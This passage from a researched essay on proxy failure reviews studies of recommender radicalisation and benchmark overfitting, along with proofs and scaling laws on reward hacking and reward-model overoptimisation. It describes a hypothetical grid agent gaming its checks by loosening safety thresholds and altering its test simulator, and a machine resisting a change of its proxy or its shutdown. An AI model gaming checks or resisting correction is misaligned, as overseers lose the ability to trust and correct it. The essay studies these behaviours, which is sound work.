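| Participant followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
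| That channel was of a more extreme type than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Participant did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Participant did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Most viewing came from a small and willing audience. 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels, and about half of the views of alternative and extremist videos came through other websites.

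The last two conditions make the definition strict. They would exclude someone who followed recommendations to an extremist channel in 2018 and then subscribed. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* points out that such findings do not rule out that recommendations first introduced viewers to these channels. Chen and colleagues call their figures a lower bound and acknowledge that the susceptible people may already have been radicalised. They also found that when a participant was watching an alternative channel, 48 per cent of the recommendations led to another alternative channel.

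In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts to try to find out what these people would have watched without recommendations. They took the viewing histories of 125 people, most of them consumers of far-right videos, from a panel of almost 88,000 Americans. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, with one taking the top suggestion in the sidebar, one a random suggestion from the sidebar, and one a random suggestion from the homepage.

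On average, the three bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for people with centrist tastes and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. When bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage.

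The bots squeezed months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories came only from desktop computers. The real people had also formed their tastes partly on YouTube, so their own choices are not a baseline free of the recommender's influence. Despite these gaps, the design gives much better evidence about cause than a list of what the site recommends. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, which used automated accounts, did find a slight drift towards the extremes. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), recommendations moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for accounts with very left-wing histories and from +0.77 to +0.79 for accounts with very right-wing ones.

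Data from 2020 onwards therefore give little support to Thomas and Uminsky's claim about radicalisation. Nobody knows whether the claim was true when people first made it, and probably nobody ever will. In 2019 YouTube changed its recommender to reduce the spread of borderline material, and the company claimed that watch time from recommendations of such material fell by half. Both teams say their findings do not cover the period before the change, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues add that testing that period would require recreating the old YouTube, which they believe is impossible. If the old system did harm and the change stopped it, the case favours the contingency side, because the company corrected the system without giving up algorithmic recommendation. If there was never much harm, the case should not be on the list.

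Neither study tested whether watch time is a good proxy for happiness, though Google used it as one. Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured how partisan the videos were. Someone could spend four hours watching politically moderate videos and regret it, and neither study would have measured that regret.

### Test sets that researchers used for years

The strongest empirical objection to the in-principle view in these years came from benchmarks. For almost a decade, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and kept the designs that scored well. CIFAR-10 has tiny photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in a thousand. Premise 4 implies that the scores should have become less informative as new designs came to suit only those pictures.

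Recht and colleagues checked this by building new versions of both test sets. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the same collection as the original, and two graduate students labelled them. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr around the same time as the originals and hired online workers to confirm the labels under nearly the same instructions. They then tested models from a decade of research on both the old and new images.

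Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The loss on ImageNet was equal to about five years of progress. There are three possible sources for such a drop:

- Chance. With 10,000 pictures this is worth about one point either way.
- Adaptation. The models may suit the old test pictures better than others of the same kind.
- Difficulty. The new pictures may be harder than the old ones.

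A single model cannot separate adaptation from difficulty, but many models can. Later designs came after more rounds of trial on the old pictures. If adaptation were to blame, they should have lost the most, and they lost the least. On ImageNet the relationship was close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old ImageNet test came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 the gain was about 1.7 points. The order of the models hardly changed. The best model on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one and the model that had been fourth came first, but their new scores were less than a tenth of a point apart.

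Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop in accuracy to harder photographs, and a further experiment supports this explanation. They recorded what share of workers had picked each photograph as an example of its class, and assembled three ImageNet test sets in which that share differed. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test when they used the photographs that most workers had agreed on, and 12 points lower when they matched the original's level of agreement as closely as they could. Although the labels were correct in both sets, this detail of data cleaning moved the scores by 14 points, about as much as the spread among the networks that came after AlexNet.

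They acknowledge that adaptation could have caused about the same drop in every model's score, which would leave the line unchanged. A harder test can also widen the differences between good models, because their scores are further below 100 per cent, and this could hide some adaptation. Ruling out both possibilities would require a new test set drawn at random from the same pool as the old one.

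Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, had been producing such test sets for years. Its organisers randomly split each competition's test data into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for all of it without knowing which part is which. They see only their public scores during the competition, and the private scores decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) used this arrangement to study 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Because the split is random, the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance, so a public score that is consistently higher than the private one suggests adaptation.

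Roelofs and colleagues found very little overfitting. In the most popular competition scored by accuracy, public and private scores still matched closely after 35,247 submissions. In two of the four largest such competitions, the top tenth of submissions showed no real gap between the two scores. The other two had gaps of about one point, and the public score was higher in only one of them. Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had larger average gaps, and all five had some flaw in their data. One did not split its data at random, another had a public test set of 90 examples, and a third had about 4,000 examples from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

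The most sensitive statistical test detected more discrepancies than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions. Some adaptation probably occurred, but it was too small to change which submissions ranked near the top or to mislead anyone much about how well they performed.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Thousands of people, some competing for money, tried to raise these scores, and the scores remained informative. The four mechanisms help explain why. A large test set leaves little room for a model to score well by luck. The new test data resembled the old, so high-scoring models did not face unfamiliar conditions. Contestants did not have the test labels and could not change them. Recht and colleagues add that researchers may have tried fewer distinct models than it seems, because most researchers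 used similar training methods on the same data.

The pressure was also lighter than the number of submissions suggests. A contestant gets one score per submission and has to guess what to change, whereas a training program calculates how to change every parameter. Training applies enough pressure that models can memorise their examples, so Kaggle's results also depended on keeping the test labels out of training. That became much harder to guarantee once developers were training language models on text from all over the web.

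A larger limitation, common with held-out data, is that both teams compared a metric with a fresh sample of the same metric, not with the goal. In the stroke study, researchers could have tested their model on thousands of new patients from the same hospitals, and it might have predicted their stroke codes just as well as before. Even if the old and new scores had matched perfectly, the researchers could not have learned from them that the model was mostly finding people who go to the doctor.

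## Proofs about proxies that leave things out, 2020 to 2026

The benchmark researchers could only compare one score with another. In a mathematical model, researchers define both the goal and the proxy, so they can calculate what happens to each. Since 2020, several groups have used such models to prove that optimising a proxy can, or must, go wrong. Both sides can accept these proofs and still disagree about whether hospitals, websites and language models meet the assumptions.

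### Why the omitted features run out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world as a list of numerical features, such as the diversity of a website's content. People want more of every feature. True utility is a formula that combines all the features into a single measure of how good the world is. The proxy is a formula that uses only some of them. A machine changes the world little by little until the proxy is as high as possible.

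Each feature has a lowest possible value, and all the features draw on the same limited pool of resources. Increasing any feature uses more of the pool, whether or not the proxy counts that feature.

In their main example, a website ranks content for its users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. The proof that diversity ends at its minimum has four steps:

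1. Suppose the proxy is as high as it can be, yet diversity is still above its minimum.
2. The machine could then lower diversity a little. The proxy stays the same, because diversity is not in it, but some resources become free.
3. The machine could spend those resources on revenue, which raises the proxy.
4. So the proxy was not as high as it could be, which contradicts step 1.

The same reasoning applies to well-being, and to every omitted feature in any model of this kind, however the machine conducts its search.

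In the example, true utility is the sum of the four features, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement quality and 6 units each of diversity and well-being, and no feature can fall below zero. Utility is then 16. If the machine keeps revenue equal to quality and diversity equal to well-being, utility rises to 20, when all four features equal 5. It then falls to about 14, when revenue and quality are each about 7 and diversity and well-being are zero.

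Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that losing the omitted features need not be bad overall. To prove harm, they add a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of utility, moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. This tends to hold when each further unit of a feature is worth less, or takes more to obtain, than the one before. They prove that if Compactness holds and an omitted feature can fall far enough, maximising the proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level.

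### A world with two features

Neth tests this result on a very small world. It has two features, *x* and *y*, neither of which can be negative. They might be happiness and beauty. True utility is *x* + *y*, but nobody can measure beauty, so the proxy is *x* alone. The resource limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

which makes each further unit of a feature cost twice as much as the unit before. This is the calculation behind the school that taught only the tested skill.

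The best possible state splits the resources equally. Then 2ˣ and 2ʸ are both 10, each feature is about 3.32, and utility is about 6.64. The proxy is highest when *y* is 0. Since 2⁰ is 1, this leaves 19 for 2ˣ, so *x* and utility are both about 4.25.

| State (*x*, *y*) | Proxy | True utility | Change from a start at (3, 3) | Change from a start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.32, 3.32) | 3.32 | 6.64 | +0.64 | +2.64 |
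| (4, 2) | 4 | 6 | 0 | +2 |
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |

As with the two schools, a machine that maximises the proxy lowers utility if it starts at (3, 3) and raises it slightly if it starts at (2, 2). From (3, 3), the machine can raise the proxy to 4 without leaving utility below its starting level. Raising the proxy by the last quarter of a unit then lowers utility by 1.75 units, because increasing *x* now takes so much that a tiny increase uses up everything that supported *y*.

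People who think proxy failure follows from optimisation itself can point out that the final state is 2.4 units short of the best one, wherever the machine starts. Their opponents can reply that the best state is seldom achievable, since nobody knows how to aim for it. If the machine starts at (2, 2), maximising a badly incomplete proxy as hard as possible is still better than doing nothing.

Neth uses this example to argue that Compactness is too weak. The two-feature world satisfies it, yet a machine that starts at (2, 2) does no harm, because *y* cannot fall below zero. If *y* could fall to −1, the machine would finish with a utility of about 3.3, lower than at either starting point. If *y* could fall to −10, it would finish with about −5.7. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising a proxy would be terrible if some omitted feature could become terrible enough, which has to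 be checked in each case.

He also argues that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every goal for which there is a limit to how bad things can get. To show this, he applies a formula to *x* + *y* that maps all utilities into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the order of any two states. Compactness no longer holds, but the machine still ends at (4.25, 0), which is still a loss for anyone who started at (3, 3), so Compactness can't explain the failure.

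### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth replaces Compactness with conditions on the states that are actually achievable:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every achievable state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today.

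Maximising the proxy drives all omitted features to their minimum. Under Minimal Balance, this means it never reaches the best state. Under Actual Balance, it leaves the world worse than at the start. The two-feature world satisfies Minimal Balance because *y* is 3.32 in its best state. It satisfies Actual Balance if it starts at (3, 3) but not if it starts at (2, 2), because utility can be as high as 4.25 when *y* is zero. The school with five hours to divide satisfies neither condition, because its best timetable gives the untested topics no time.

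The difference in utility between the proxy's final state and the best state also gives the value of measuring what the proxy leaves out. In the two-feature world, it would be worth sacrificing up to 2.4 units of utility to find out how to measure beauty and maximise the true goal.

Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the present state of most things is at least somewhat well-rounded. His example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might gain by publishing many more papers that were slightly less significant. But if the papers had no significance, no number of them would make up for it.

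Given the earlier theorem, Actual Balance comes very close to assuming the conclusion it supports. Under Actual Balance, losing a certain feature would make things worse than they are today, and by the theorem, full maximisation loses that feature. The argument isn't empty, but the dispute is now about particular cases rather than mathematics, as the contingency side wants. The in-principle side also benefits, because it needs only one vital feature. A critic of hospital waiting-time targets needn't list everything they leave out, or measure any of it. The criticism holds if a hospital with no follow-up appointments would be worse than the present one and managers pursuing the target could bring this about.

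Adding the missing features to the proxy does not fully solve the problem either, because the proxy may still weight them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers proxies that include every feature people care about and increase with each of them. It proves that some such proxy leads to the worst of the states in which no feature can rise unless another falls.

However, a guarantee that some such proxy will cause trouble is weak. In Neth's world, a proxy that counts both features but gives *x* twice its proper weight leads to a utility of about 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64. The machine gives up *y* entirely only if the weight on *x* is at least 19 times the weight on *y*. Rough weights may be good enough here, although a designer who has no idea how much *y* matters cannot be sure of getting within a factor of 19.

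### Proxies that can never mislead

These results concern where a machine ends up after maximising the proxy completely. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask instead whether any improvement in the proxy, at any stage, could make things worse. They work with policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and reward functions, which give every policy an expected total reward. Two reward functions are "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are "unhackable", and switching to a policy that scores higher on one never lowers the score on the other.

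Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it can rank a worse choice above a better one. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse choice above a better one, so it is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen. It still scores cleaning those two rooms as highly as cleaning all three, and it can score one of two equally good choices above the other.

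Wrong weights can be harmless in the same way. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that treats them as equal never reverses the true order. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy can reverse the order, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Take the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom, with every room again worth 1, and compare two policies:

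| Policy | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Clean all three rooms with probability 1/6, otherwise clean nothing | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The gamble scores higher on the proxy and is worth less to the owner, so the pair of reward functions is hackable after all.

The simplest form of the general proof follows the same pattern, using gambles between the best policy and the worst one. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth as much to the owner as a 1/3 chance of cleaning everything, but on the proxy it scores the same as a zero chance. Any gamble with a probability between those two, such as 1/6, is worse than the kitchen policy on the goal but better on the proxy. Avoiding such reversals requires every policy to match the same gamble on both reward functions, and then the two functions rank all policies identically.

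Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a machine can choose any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one gives every policy the same reward, which makes it useless as a guide. The result still holds if the machine considers only nearly optimal policies, or only policies with very little randomness.

The answer changes when the machine must choose from a finite list of policies, because there is then always an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the goal. One way to find such a proxy is to change the goal's reward function gradually, in a direction that would eventually reverse the order of two policies. Two policies must tie before they change places, and a tie does not count as a reversal. If the change stops at the first tie, the new function ranks some policies as equal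 that the goal ranked differently, but it does not reverse the order of any.

A researcher who picks one of 50 finished image classifiers is choosing from a finite list. Training a language model is probably closer to the unrestricted case, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word and training can shift those probabilities by tiny amounts. Even for a finite list, the proof shows only that a safe proxy exists, not that the one a developer has chosen is safe.

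This impossibility result is impressive, but it concerns a very demanding standard. A proxy counts as hackable even if the reversal is tiny or involves a policy that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would combine low proxy reward with high true reward and is no cause for concern. They consider their definition arguably too strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising an imperfect proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. That failure rate supports their advice to test trained systems before using them, but it also suggests that something besides hackability determines which proxies fail.

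*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which is closer to what most people mean by failure. The definition applies only to proxies that correlate with the goal under some reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before further training. Such a proxy is hackable if maximising it achieves the goal less well than the reference policy did. Neth's proxy is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense wherever the machine starts. If we treat the starting point as the reference policy and ignore the correlation requirement, the proxy is hackable in Laidlaw's sense from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2).

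### How much a machine would need to know

If nearly every proxy is imperfect, the next question is how much information a proxy needs to be good enough. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy address this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* for objectives that depend only on the outcome a machine produces, not on the actions it takes.

They define a catastrophe by comparing two robots. An untrained robot falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward function might rearrange the whole world into something useless to people. The untrained robot does much less harm, and they call any performance below a chosen threshold between the two results a catastrophe.

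They then prove a lower bound on the information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the objective has to cover. The objective has to cover many, because the designer fixes it before anyone knows what the machine will be able to bring about, and some of those outcomes may turn out to be impossible.

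Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer wants a safe result 90 per cent of the time. In the simplest version of the model, the first factor is about 8.5 bits and the second is a million, so the objective must contain at least 8.5 million bits. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 8.5 million choices. For a realistic coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might run to millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured either factor.

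One of their examples is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with a reward based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent can reduce them by loosening the safety thresholds, and it can pass the tests by altering the simulator. A designer who notices either trick can forbid it, but the proof is about the remaining tricks, which are too numerous to list in advance.

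The weakest assumption is that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences are more regular than that. Someone who objects to a blackout in March will also object to one in April. Marklund and colleagues recognise this and extend the proof to groups of equally good outcomes. The second factor then depends on how often the machine can attain an outcome in a given group. They argue that this factor may stay just as large, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together.

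That is plausible for narrow groups and doubtful for broad ones. Suppose one group is "the grid works and nobody has touched the safety systems", and a capable machine could achieve some version of it half the time. With the other numbers unchanged, the bound drops from 8.5 million bits to 17. This is only a minimum, and a safe objective might need far more, but the proof would no longer give any reason to think the task impossible. The proof's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how far human preferences fall into broad, simple groups.

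The same paper proves that limiting the machine can make a poor proxy useful again. The machine maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from harmless default behaviour. As long as some default policies may turn out better than others, some combination of proxy and penalty size improves on the default, however little information people supply. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law.

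To see why, suppose a robot has two harmless ways of stacking boxes and the proxy identifies the better one 51 per cent of the time. If the robot slightly favours the one with the higher score, the average result improves. The penalty keeps the robot away from rare, extreme plans, where a high proxy score is most likely to be an error. But the improvement may be tiny, and the proof doesn't show which penalty is right. In practice, choosing the penalty is much the same problem as knowing when to stop training.

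### Which assumptions can fail

Someone who thinks proxy failure is contingent can accept all these theorems and deny that a given system meets their assumptions.

| Result | Must the proxy stay fixed? | Must the machine maximise it fully? | Must features compete for resources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted features fall to their minimum | Yes | Yes, in the long run | Yes |
| Nearly every proxy is hackable | No, a replacement would be hackable too | No | No |
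| A safe objective needs a great deal of information | Yes, from before the machine learns what it can do | Yes | No |

The 2020 model offers the most support to the contingency side, and Neth's balance conditions rely on its assumptions. Because both describe only the long run, Neth quotes Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead", but he thinks it would be foolish to rely on dying before the proxy fails. In his example, a machine that stops at (4, 2) has done no harm from either starting point, but a more capable machine gets closer to the maximum, where nearly all the damage happens.

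Competition for resources is easier to check. An eye clinic has a fixed number of doctors' hours, so time for new patients must be taken from other work. The four-step proof does not apply to the image classifiers, because the same design improvements raised their accuracy on both the old photographs and the new ones, with no tradeoff between the two. The machine must also be able to control the omitted feature. Neth accepts that a lack of control might prevent proxy failure, but he thinks it unwise to count on this.

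The 2020 model also leaves out measurement error, so a system could violate all of the model's assumptions and still have the extreme errors that concern Maier and colleagues.

Skalse and colleagues make far weaker assumptions, so it is hard to argue that a particular system's features exempt it from their theorem. But they prove less about what will happen. The contingency side can accept that a reversal exists somewhere and still ask how large it is and how likely training is to reach it.

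### Changing the proxy as one goes

People usually revisit the targets they set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore extend their model so that, at regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and either gives the machine a new proxy or turns it off.

This is not enough by itself, because in the worst case the machine destroys a huge amount of an omitted feature to gain a tiny amount of a counted one before the first check. The only safe policy against such a machine is to turn it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine lowers an omitted feature only to use the freed resources to increase the proxy.

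The person then needs to know each feature's sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a small increase in the feature, divided by the resources that increase uses. If the proxy contains the features with the highest sensitivities, small increases in the proxy are guaranteed to increase true utility. The sensitivities change as the world changes, so the person updates the proxy. The machine must move slowly enough to stay within the range where the guarantee holds between checks.

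In Neth's world, suppose the machine has been maximising *x* and has reached (4, 2). Adding a little more *x* now takes four times as many resources as adding the same amount of *y*, and adds no more utility than *y* would, so the person makes *y* the proxy. The machine moves resources from *x* to *y*, and utility rises from 6 to 6.64, when both features equal 3.32. If nobody intervenes then, the machine continues to (0, 4.25), where utility is again 4.25.

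Neth's main objection is that people rely on proxies for what they cannot measure, and here nobody could measure *y*. Working out that *y* had become the better investment also required knowing how both features contribute to true utility, and someone who knew all this would hardly need a proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stronger version is guaranteed to reach the best possible state, but it requires the machine to hold every feature outside the current proxy constant. Neth doubts that a machine can do this for features that nobody can measure, but he accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure.

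The objection is decisive when nobody can observe the omitted feature, but weaker when observing it is only slow or expensive, which is probably more common. The English eye hospital could have counted its cancelled follow-up appointments at any time. Once incident forms showed that patients were losing their sight, an official could have added follow-ups to the target without a formula for good health care, knowing only that they had become more urgent than new appointments. But the forms arrived only after patients had been harmed, so if the remedy worked at all, it worked with a delay.

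The delay matters more the further the system moves in the meantime. In Neth's example, a machine that goes from (4, 2) to (4.25, 0) between two checks does all the damage before anyone can respond, and the proxy barely changes. AI training is fast, which makes this worse, but developers can pause a training run and examine the model before anyone uses it, while a hospital has to keep treating patients.

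The information bound also stops applying if the proxy changes, because its proof covers only objectives fixed in advance. In the simplest version of the model, people who know which outcomes are attainable can pick out a safe one with about ten bits, instead of needing a list of a million alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that people could give feedback as they watch the machine act, or that the machine could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, but they leave open when this would be safe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback* partly addresses this by proving that its corrected proxy is not hackable in Laidlaw's sense, so maximising it leaves people no worse off than the reference policy would.

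Every version of this remedy requires the machine to accept the new proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat this as something designers must ensure, and Neth's example shows why it might be hard. Changing the proxy at (4, 2) lowers *x* from 4 to 3.32, so a machine that plans ahead to maximise *x* would do better by preventing the change. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks getting a machine to accept being switched off is probably easier than finding the right proxy for every situation.

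## How hard a metric can be optimised before results get worse, 2022 to 2026

The theorems about omitted features show what happens if a machine maximises a proxy completely. Developers stop long before that, so they need to know how far they can optimise a proxy before results get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

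### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues tested whether an assistant's answers keep improving as it is trained against a reward model. Asking people to judge the answers at many stages would have taken too many judgements, so they replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the goal. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

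They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers to a question and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, which leaves the model unchanged. The other method was reinforcement learning, the usual way of training a model on a reward.

Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each method had moved the system from its starting point. It is calculated by taking the optimised system's answers, finding how many times likelier each one has become, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. If a model drops half of its answers and gives each of the others twice as often, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Gao and colleagues defined *d* as the square root of the divergence, so *d* is about 0.83 in this case. For a model that keeps only one answer in a thousand, *d* is about 2.6.

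Two formulas fitted the results well:

- Best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The starting model scores zero. A larger α means faster early gains, and a larger β means they turn into losses sooner. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the first formula, the gold score is *d*(1 − 0.2*d*). It rises to 1.25 at *d* = 2.5, then falls back to zero at *d* = 5.

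With best-of-*n*, reaching that peak takes about 1,400 answers per question, but losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. At 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, the score in this example would still be about 1.16. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each training step starts from the result of the previous one. On its curve, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-*n*.

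The same *d* doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. Reinforcement learning needed a larger *d* both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached the higher gold peak.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also led to better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A language model five times larger gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues tested only two language model sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

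Both sides can use these results. As the in-principle side predicts, the gold score generally rose and then fell under two quite different methods. But the turning point depended on things that developers control, and it was partly predictable. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested up to 60,000.

The main limitation is that the gold model is itself a proxy for what people want. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human judgements, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A gold score that copied those judgements would have counted this as a success. They also warn that reward models may share errors, and that their GPT-3 models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They expect that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

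### What later experiments found

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods over-optimise too, and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits their results, measured by how often GPT-4 judged the model's answers better than human-written ones. Correcting for the well-known tendency to reward long answers changed the trade-off between distance and quality, but did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

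Lambert's lecture slides describe the same recurring pattern in training on human feedback: the training reward keeps rising while scores on other evaluations peak and then decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) clarified the dependence on data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* could reach. This peak grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40 per cent. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

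Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit on what any system can gain from a given number of comparisons. Some proxies in their mathematical model come close to this limit without becoming harmful, because each answer's score is the best possible estimate of its quality given the data. Answers that nobody has compared get an average score, so optimisation doesn't favour them. More optimisation eventually stops helping, but it doesn't lower the expected quality of the answers.

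This result helps the contingency side because it shows that limited information alone does not cause reversal. The proxy must also score some answers more highly than the evidence justifies. The other side can reply that nobody knows how to train a reward model whose scores are justified for every answer a search might find. Aouad and colleagues used no human judgements either, and they list this as future work.

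### When the highest scores are mostly error

Suppose that metric = goal + error, where the goal and the error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). An answer that scores 3 then has an expected goal value of 1.5. As in the benign case of ability and luck in exam marks, a higher score always means a higher expected goal value, but here each extra point of score adds only half a point because the goal and the error vary equally.

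The next case adds a rare glitch, in which one answer in 10,000 contains an odd string of text that adds a random bonus of between a thousand and a million points, whatever the answer's quality. The table gives the average goal value of the highest-scoring answer.

| Answers to choose from | Without the glitch | With the glitch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
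| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

With 1,000 answers, about nine times out of ten none has the glitch, so picking the highest-scoring answer works. The highest-scoring of 100,000 answers almost always has the glitch, and answers with the glitch are only average in quality. As the number of answers grows, the quality of the chosen answer rises and then falls, much as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even though the glitch is unrelated to quality.

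This is the effect of heavy-tailed error, whose extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Strictly, an error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as *x* grows. A very high score probably combines a good answer with an error that raises the score when the goal and the error both follow bell curves, but it probably reflects an ordinary answer with one enormous error when the error has a much heavier tail than the goal.

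The correlation between a proxy and a goal is a poor guide to how hard someone can safely optimise the proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with heavy-tailed error and a correlation of 0.9, selecting much less than the top half of options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal distributions, their approximate formula implies that a correlation of 0.99 is good enough for selecting one option in 50 billion. These figures are rough, but the difference between 14 per cent and one in 50 billion comes entirely from the shape of the error distribution.

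### Why actual harm requires dependence

The last column of the table falls to zero, which is the average of all answers, but not below it. This is true of any error unrelated to the goal.

If a metric's errors are unrelated to quality, keeping only high-scoring answers can't lower the average goal value below where it started, though the average may fall from its peak. For example, if two answers have goal values of 1 and 2 and the minimum score is 10, the first passes only if its error is at least 9, and the second only if its error is at least 8. The better answer therefore passes at least as often as the worse one. The same is true of every such pair, so selection can't make good answers rarer among those kept than they were at the start.

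A proxy that leaves people worse off than when they started must therefore have errors that depend on the goal, with large positive errors on bad options. The imaginary reward model that favoured ever longer answers had such errors. If Gao and colleagues' best-of-*n* formula held at distances beyond the point where the gain disappears, the gold score would drop below zero, which errors unrelated to the goal could not explain.

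Dependence between a goal and the error in its proxy doesn't always make optimisation harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi study the case where the goal and the error both follow bell curves but depend on each other. Their formula implies that if the proxy correlates positively with the goal before selection, selecting for higher scores keeps raising the expected goal. The dependence only changes how much the expected goal rises with each extra point of score.

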